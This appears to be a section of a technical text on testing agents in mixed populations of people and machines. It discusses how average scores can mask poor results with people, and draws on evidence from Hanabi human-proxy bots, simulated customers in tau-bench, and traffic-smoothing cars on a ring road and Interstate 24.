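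## Training and testing for a mix of people and machines

Many deployed agents will interact with both people and other machines. Suppose machines make up a share p of such a *mixed population*, and its members meet in random pairs. Then p² of encounters are between two machines, (1 − p)² are between two people, and 2p(1 − p) are between a person and a machine.

### How an average can hide the people

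Suppose agent A scores 10 with machines and 2 with people, while agent B scores 8 with both. Over all its partners, A averages

10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p,

which is higher than B's 8 only if p is above 0.75.

| Machine share | Encounters between a person and a machine | A's average | B's average | A's score with people | B's score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 18% | 2.8 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
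| **50%** | 50% | 6.0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| **75%** | 38% | 8.0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| **90%** | 18% | 9.2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

At a machine share of 90%, a developer who compares averages will choose A, although people who meet it get 2 points instead of 8. Few of A's partners are people, so their low scores barely affect its average. But nine out of ten of each person's encounters are with machines. Encounters between people and machines are equally rare at machine shares of 10% and 90%, yet each person has nine times as many of them at 90%.

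The threshold also depends on how the tester counts encounters. The formula averages over each machine's partners, so if all the machines run agent A, an encounter between two of them counts twice. If the tester counts every encounter once, A needs a machine share above 6/7, or about 86%, to score higher. If people can avoid A, its average score rises as they leave, because its remaining partners are mostly machines.

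Training that maximises the average has the same flaw, since it favours A's habits whenever machines make up more than three quarters of the practice partners. A developer can instead require a minimum score with people, or train the agent to maximise the lower of its two scores. An agent that can tell people from machines can use A's habits with machines and B's with people, for an average of 8 + 2p. If it is unsure who its partner is, A's habits give a higher expected score only when it is more than 75% sure that the partner is a machine.

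### What each test can establish

To report scores by type of partner, a tester needs partners of each type. The cheaper ones leave more open about people.

| Partners in the test | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents from other runs of the same method** | The method does not produce conflicting habits | Whether people share the habits it produces |
| **Held-out artificial partners** | The agent copes with partners it did not train with | Whether any of them behave like people |
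| **Recordings of people** | The agent fits in with what people did | How people would respond to the agent |
| **Human proxies that react** | The agent works with a model of people | Whether real people react as the model does |
| **Live people** | The agent worked with these people in this setting | How other people would do, or the same people months later |

Chirra and colleagues say that a high score between agents from different training runs is necessary but not sufficient for coordination with strangers. That is reasonable as a test of a training method, but a single agent could coordinate with people despite a low score. In the passing game, for example, it could share people's habit even when agents from other runs did not.

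Testers usually create held-out partners by varying the random seed, the network, the amount of training or the learning algorithm. Chirra and colleagues note that this variation doesn't make the partners representative of real ones.

ZSC-Eval, a toolkit from 2024, is designed to choose held-out partners more carefully. It rewards artificial partners for particular habits, then selects a set whose best responses differ from one another. It also divides an agent's score with each partner by the score that a best response would reach. An agent that scores 50 with a clumsy partner, where the best possible score is 60, gets 0.83, while one that scores 100 out of a possible 200 gets 0.5.

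Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, tests agents in groups that include background players they did not train with. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. But the background players are also machines, and the score is the average return of the tested agents alone. If people took the background roles, the score would not measure how well those people did.

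An agent's results can change drastically depending on how many of the agents around it are copies of itself. In the driving tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, the imitation model left the road in 1.1% of cases among recorded road users, but in 53.5% when it controlled every road user in the scene. The reason is unclear. A test with only one such car among recorded drivers would not have revealed the problem.

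### Hanabi bots built from human games

In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues launched the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which gives researchers a common set of human proxies that react to their partners' moves. The proxies are four Hanabi bots, two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

They first used behaviour cloning on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. The clones often failed in positions that the recordings did not cover. When copies played together, the two-player clones scored 0 in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. Dizdarević and colleagues then improved the clones by self-play, using each original clone τ as an anchor policy. Training minimised

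L(π) = (1 − λ) L_SP(π) + λ D(τ ‖ π),

where L_SP is again the self-play term. Afterwards, all four bots scored 0 in fewer than 0.4% of games.

The improvement made the bots slightly less like people. In unseen two-player games, the bots' most probable move matched the person's 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the clones' did. With three players, it matched 43% or 44% of the time. These rates are hard to judge without knowing how often two people in the same position would agree, because Hanabi often allows several sensible moves. In two-player games, the person's move was among the bot's top two choices 82% of the time and among its top four 95% of the time.

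The bots also gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information on a card when they played it. These measures are averages over whole games, so a bot could match people on both and still give hints in different situations.

Dizdarević and colleagues released 3,079 games but keep the bots and most of the games private so that developers can't tailor agents to them. Researchers register an experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games with the bots on the challenge's server. On the leaderboard, an agent trained as a best response to a clone trained on all the two-player games averaged 22.59 points with the bots, compared with 19.41 for one that used only the released games. Some of that gain may come from knowledge of human habits, but if everyone had the bots, nobody could tell how much came from practice with the test partners.

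An optional second part asks agents to predict people's moves, which turns out to be a very different skill from playing well with them. Among the two-player agents limited to the released data, a plain clone predicted moves best but averaged only 2.12 points with the bots.

The bots represent a skilled community with shared conventions. The lowest score in the released two-player games is 13, so none of those teams lost all three lives. The bots can respond to what a partner did earlier in a game, but they don't learn from one game to the next or lose patience with a bad partner. Dizdarević and colleagues did not test the bots in games with live people, and they say the ultimate validation requires doing so.

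### Simulated customers and real ones

τ-bench, a widely used test that pairs language-model agents with simulated customers, has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The customer receives a goal, such as returning an order, and talks to the agent. The agent can look up and change records but has to follow company policy. It succeeds if the final database matches the expected one exactly and its replies contain any information the task asks for.

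When Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customers with people, the agent failed in 36.4% of conversations. With the most favourable simulators it failed in 22.2%, so a developer relying on those simulators would miss about two fifths of the failures.

Small differences in behaviour add up to this gap. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. In one retail task, a person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to return an air purifier, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and needed three.

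A simulator can also match the success rate without behaving like a person. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap between simulated and human success rates:

calibration error = Σ w_b × |simulated success in group b − human success in group b|,

where w_b is the share of tasks in group b. GPT-4o's error was 9.6 percentage points, hardly more than the 8.1 points between separate groups of people. But its communication style scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's, compared with 87.4 between groups of people.

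Seshadri and colleagues found that changing only the model that simulated the customer raised an agent's success rate on retail tasks from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

Their comparison with people also shows how errors can cancel in an average. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of simulated success from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. The average with people in the United States was 45.2%, about five points lower. The calibration error was larger, at 15.1 points, because the simulation overestimated success in some cases and underestimated it in others.

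Part of that error probably comes from how they chose the tasks. They measured simulated success over only five runs, and an agent with a true success rate of 30% will fail all five about one time in six. Some tasks at the 0% level were therefore easier than they looked, and agents would have done better on them in a second test with the same simulator. This can't easily explain the error in the middle of the range, where tasks with 60% simulated success had 39.0% success with people.

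The agent's success rate also varied by dialect, which the average does not show. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the latter group had only 22 people.

Simulations can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault in each. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the failures with people. People misunderstood the task or left out part of it more often than simulated users did, and an agent could learn to catch these mistakes.

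Asking a simulator to act more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people, and its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks they tried. Seshadri and colleagues had some success with a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the error for groups the simulator had represented badly.

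A simulated customer may also fail to follow its instructions, whether or not it resembles a person. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks for this. In one example, the customer gives its phone number before the agent asks, so the agent skips the step of gathering information. The most common failure hardly affects the agent's score, so a tester who looks only at that score is unlikely to notice it.

τ-bench's scores often differ from customers' judgments. People in Zhou and colleagues' study considered 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures to be successful, and they judged 33% of its successes to be failures or only partial successes. Language models can't replace human raters, since GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

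### One controlled car on a ring road

Traffic researchers have also tested machines designed to work among people. In dense traffic, a small slowdown can grow into a stop-and-go wave as each driver brakes a little harder than the one ahead. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether one controlled car could calm such waves.

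One experiment used 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres around. People drove all but one of the cars normally, with instructions to close any gap that opened and not to overtake. In the remaining car, a person steered and a computer could control the speed.

The main controller held a set speed unless the gap ahead became too small. At equal speeds, the car began to slow when the gap fell below 6 metres, and it aimed for a complete stop at 4.5 metres. These distances increased when it was catching up with the car ahead:

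gap = g + v²/(2d),

where g is the distance at equal speeds, v is the closing speed and d is an assumed rate of braking. At a closing speed of 3 metres per second, the car began to slow at 15 metres and aimed to stop at 7.5. By driving at the average speed of traffic, it covered the same distance as the others with less braking, and the gap ahead of it absorbed the wave.

Stern and colleagues also had a trained driver follow the same strategy by hand. A third experiment used a different controller, which relied on the car's own average speed over the previous 38 seconds rather than a speed set from outside. The table compares the first period with waves to the best period under control, across all cars.

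| Change | Computer, set speed | Trained driver, set speed | Computer, own average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Variation in speed** | −80.8% | −49.5% | −54.7% |
| **Fuel use** | −42.5% | −22.1% | −28.1% |
| **Hard braking** | −98.6% | −76.2% | −74.4% |
| **Cars per hour** | +14.1% | +9.8% | −2.5% |

The waves returned when the controlled car went back to normal driving, which is good evidence that its behaviour had reduced them. But the table reports the best period from one short run of each strategy. In the first experiment, the controller worked best at 7.5 metres per second. At 6.5 it slightly reduced the number of cars per hour, and at 8 the car was faster than the traffic and the wave came back.

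Fewer than 5% of the cars were machine-controlled, but drivers around the whole ring benefited. Scores from separate pairs would not have shown this, because only one driver was directly behind the machine-controlled car and the effect spread from that driver to the others. Testers can only learn how a group like this performs by running the full mix of people and machines.

Stern and colleagues note that on a road with several lanes, unlike on the ring, a large gap may encourage other drivers to change lanes. If drivers keep cutting in, the car loses the space it needs to absorb waves. People in other experiments have taken advantage of cooperative machines in similar ways.

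### A hundred cars on a motorway

The follow-up took place in normal traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, from 14 to 18 November 2022. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* describes a fleet of 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues with volunteer drivers. The project, CIRCLES, aimed to reduce fuel use for all traffic, including cars without the equipment.

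*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes the system's two layers. A central planner combined live traffic data with reports from the fleet and sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network. A controller in each car then adjusted the car's speed in place of the normal cruise control. The team tried several types of controller, some using reinforcement learning. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one trained on recordings of real traffic from the motorway, so its training included human driving from the start.

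Roadside cameras tracked every vehicle on part of the route, including those outside the fleet. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports from these data that a single controlled car in one of the four lanes reduced swings in speed and differences in speed between vehicles. This suggests that the ring-road effect can persist when drivers change lanes.

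The evidence on fuel savings is weaker. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post by Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15% to 20% for traffic near the controlled cars. That would exceed the U.S. Department of Energy's listed target of at least 10% for the project. But the figure excludes other traffic, which may differ in lane or time of day, so it isn't an estimate for the whole road.

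Five mornings is also a small sample when congestion varies so much from day to day. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) later analyzed nine weeks of weekday rush hours from 2024, with more than 500,000 vehicle paths. A record that long would make it easier to distinguish the effect of a fleet from an unusually good week.

### A test procedure

The evidence from games, customer service and traffic suggests a procedure that starts with cheap partners and ends with live people:

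1. Estimate which partners the agent will meet, and how the share of machines may change.
2. Use artificial partners and several simulators to compare many versions of the agent and discard the weak ones.
3. Test the remaining versions with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and check whether the ranking stays the same.
4. Report scores separately for machines, for people overall and for the group of people with the lowest score.
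5. Ask people which version they would rather work with.
6. Repeat the test at several machine shares, and again after people have become used to the agent.

Zhou and colleagues recommend combining broad simulation with a smaller human check, since repeating every simulated task with people would be slow and unnecessary. The human check should influence which agent is chosen. If two versions change rank order when people take part, the simulator was unsuitable for choosing between them, however well it matched the average.

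Separate scores matter for different groups of people, as well as for people and machines. To find the worst-served group, a tester has to recruit enough people from each. If success rates are near 45%, reliably detecting a ten-point difference between two groups takes about 390 independent conversations per group. Seshadri and colleagues had about 40 people per group with four tasks each, which is enough to detect a difference of about 16 points at best. They found no significant differences between countries, but they could easily have missed smaller differences.

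For tasks done in pairs, the tester can measure an agent's scores with machines and with people once, then calculate its average for any proportion of machine partners. This works only if people treat the agent the same way however common it is. For larger groups, the tester should try mixtures with a few machines, many machines and mostly machines, and record how everyone does, including people who never deal with the agent directly. Here too, the tester needs more than one measure, because gains on one can come with losses on another. In the third ring-road experiment, fuel use fell by 28% while slightly fewer cars got through.

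Tests should measure whether people like working with an agent separately from its score, because people may dislike an agent that scores well, as some of the best Hanabi players did. If people can refuse to work with the agent, a high score with those who continue is weak evidence of how well it would do with everyone else.

The final round should include some of the same people, after weeks of normal use, and newcomers who know the agent only by reputation. As in the merging example, the developer should record which version each person used. If scores fall among returning users but not among newcomers, people have probably learned to exploit the agent or stopped making an effort with it. If scores fall in both groups, the agent's reputation may have changed how people treat it, or the task may have become harder. A control group that works with human partners over the same period can help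 distinguish these explanations.
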